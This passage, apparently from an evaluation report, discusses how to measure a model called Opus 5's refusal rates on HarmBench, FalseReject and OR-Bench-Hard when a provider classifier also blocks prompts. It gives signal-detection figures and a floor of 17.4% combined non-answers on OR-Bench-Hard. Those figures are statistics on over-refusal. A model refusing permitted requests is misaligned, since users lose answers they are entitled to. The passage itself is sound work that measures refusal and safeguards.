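The first row treats every blocked prompt as one that the model would have answered, which makes the model look too lax. The second row leaves out the blocked prompts, but the blocked prompts may not be typical. Without the classifier, the model might have refused anywhere from 59.7% to 94.3% of all the HarmBench prompts. The d' of 1.2 and c of 0.4 calculated earlier for Opus 5 on HarmBench and FalseReject have the same problem as the first row, since they also count blocked prompts as answered.

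The classifier may target only some kinds of harm, so its low d' doesn't mean it is badly made. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports such systems sensibly, giving model refusals and provider blocks as shares of the same total and then adding them.

The combined rates are the right measure for a user who only wants to know whether a request will be answered. But even if preference training eliminated all of Opus 5's own refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, the combined rate would still be at least 17.4%.
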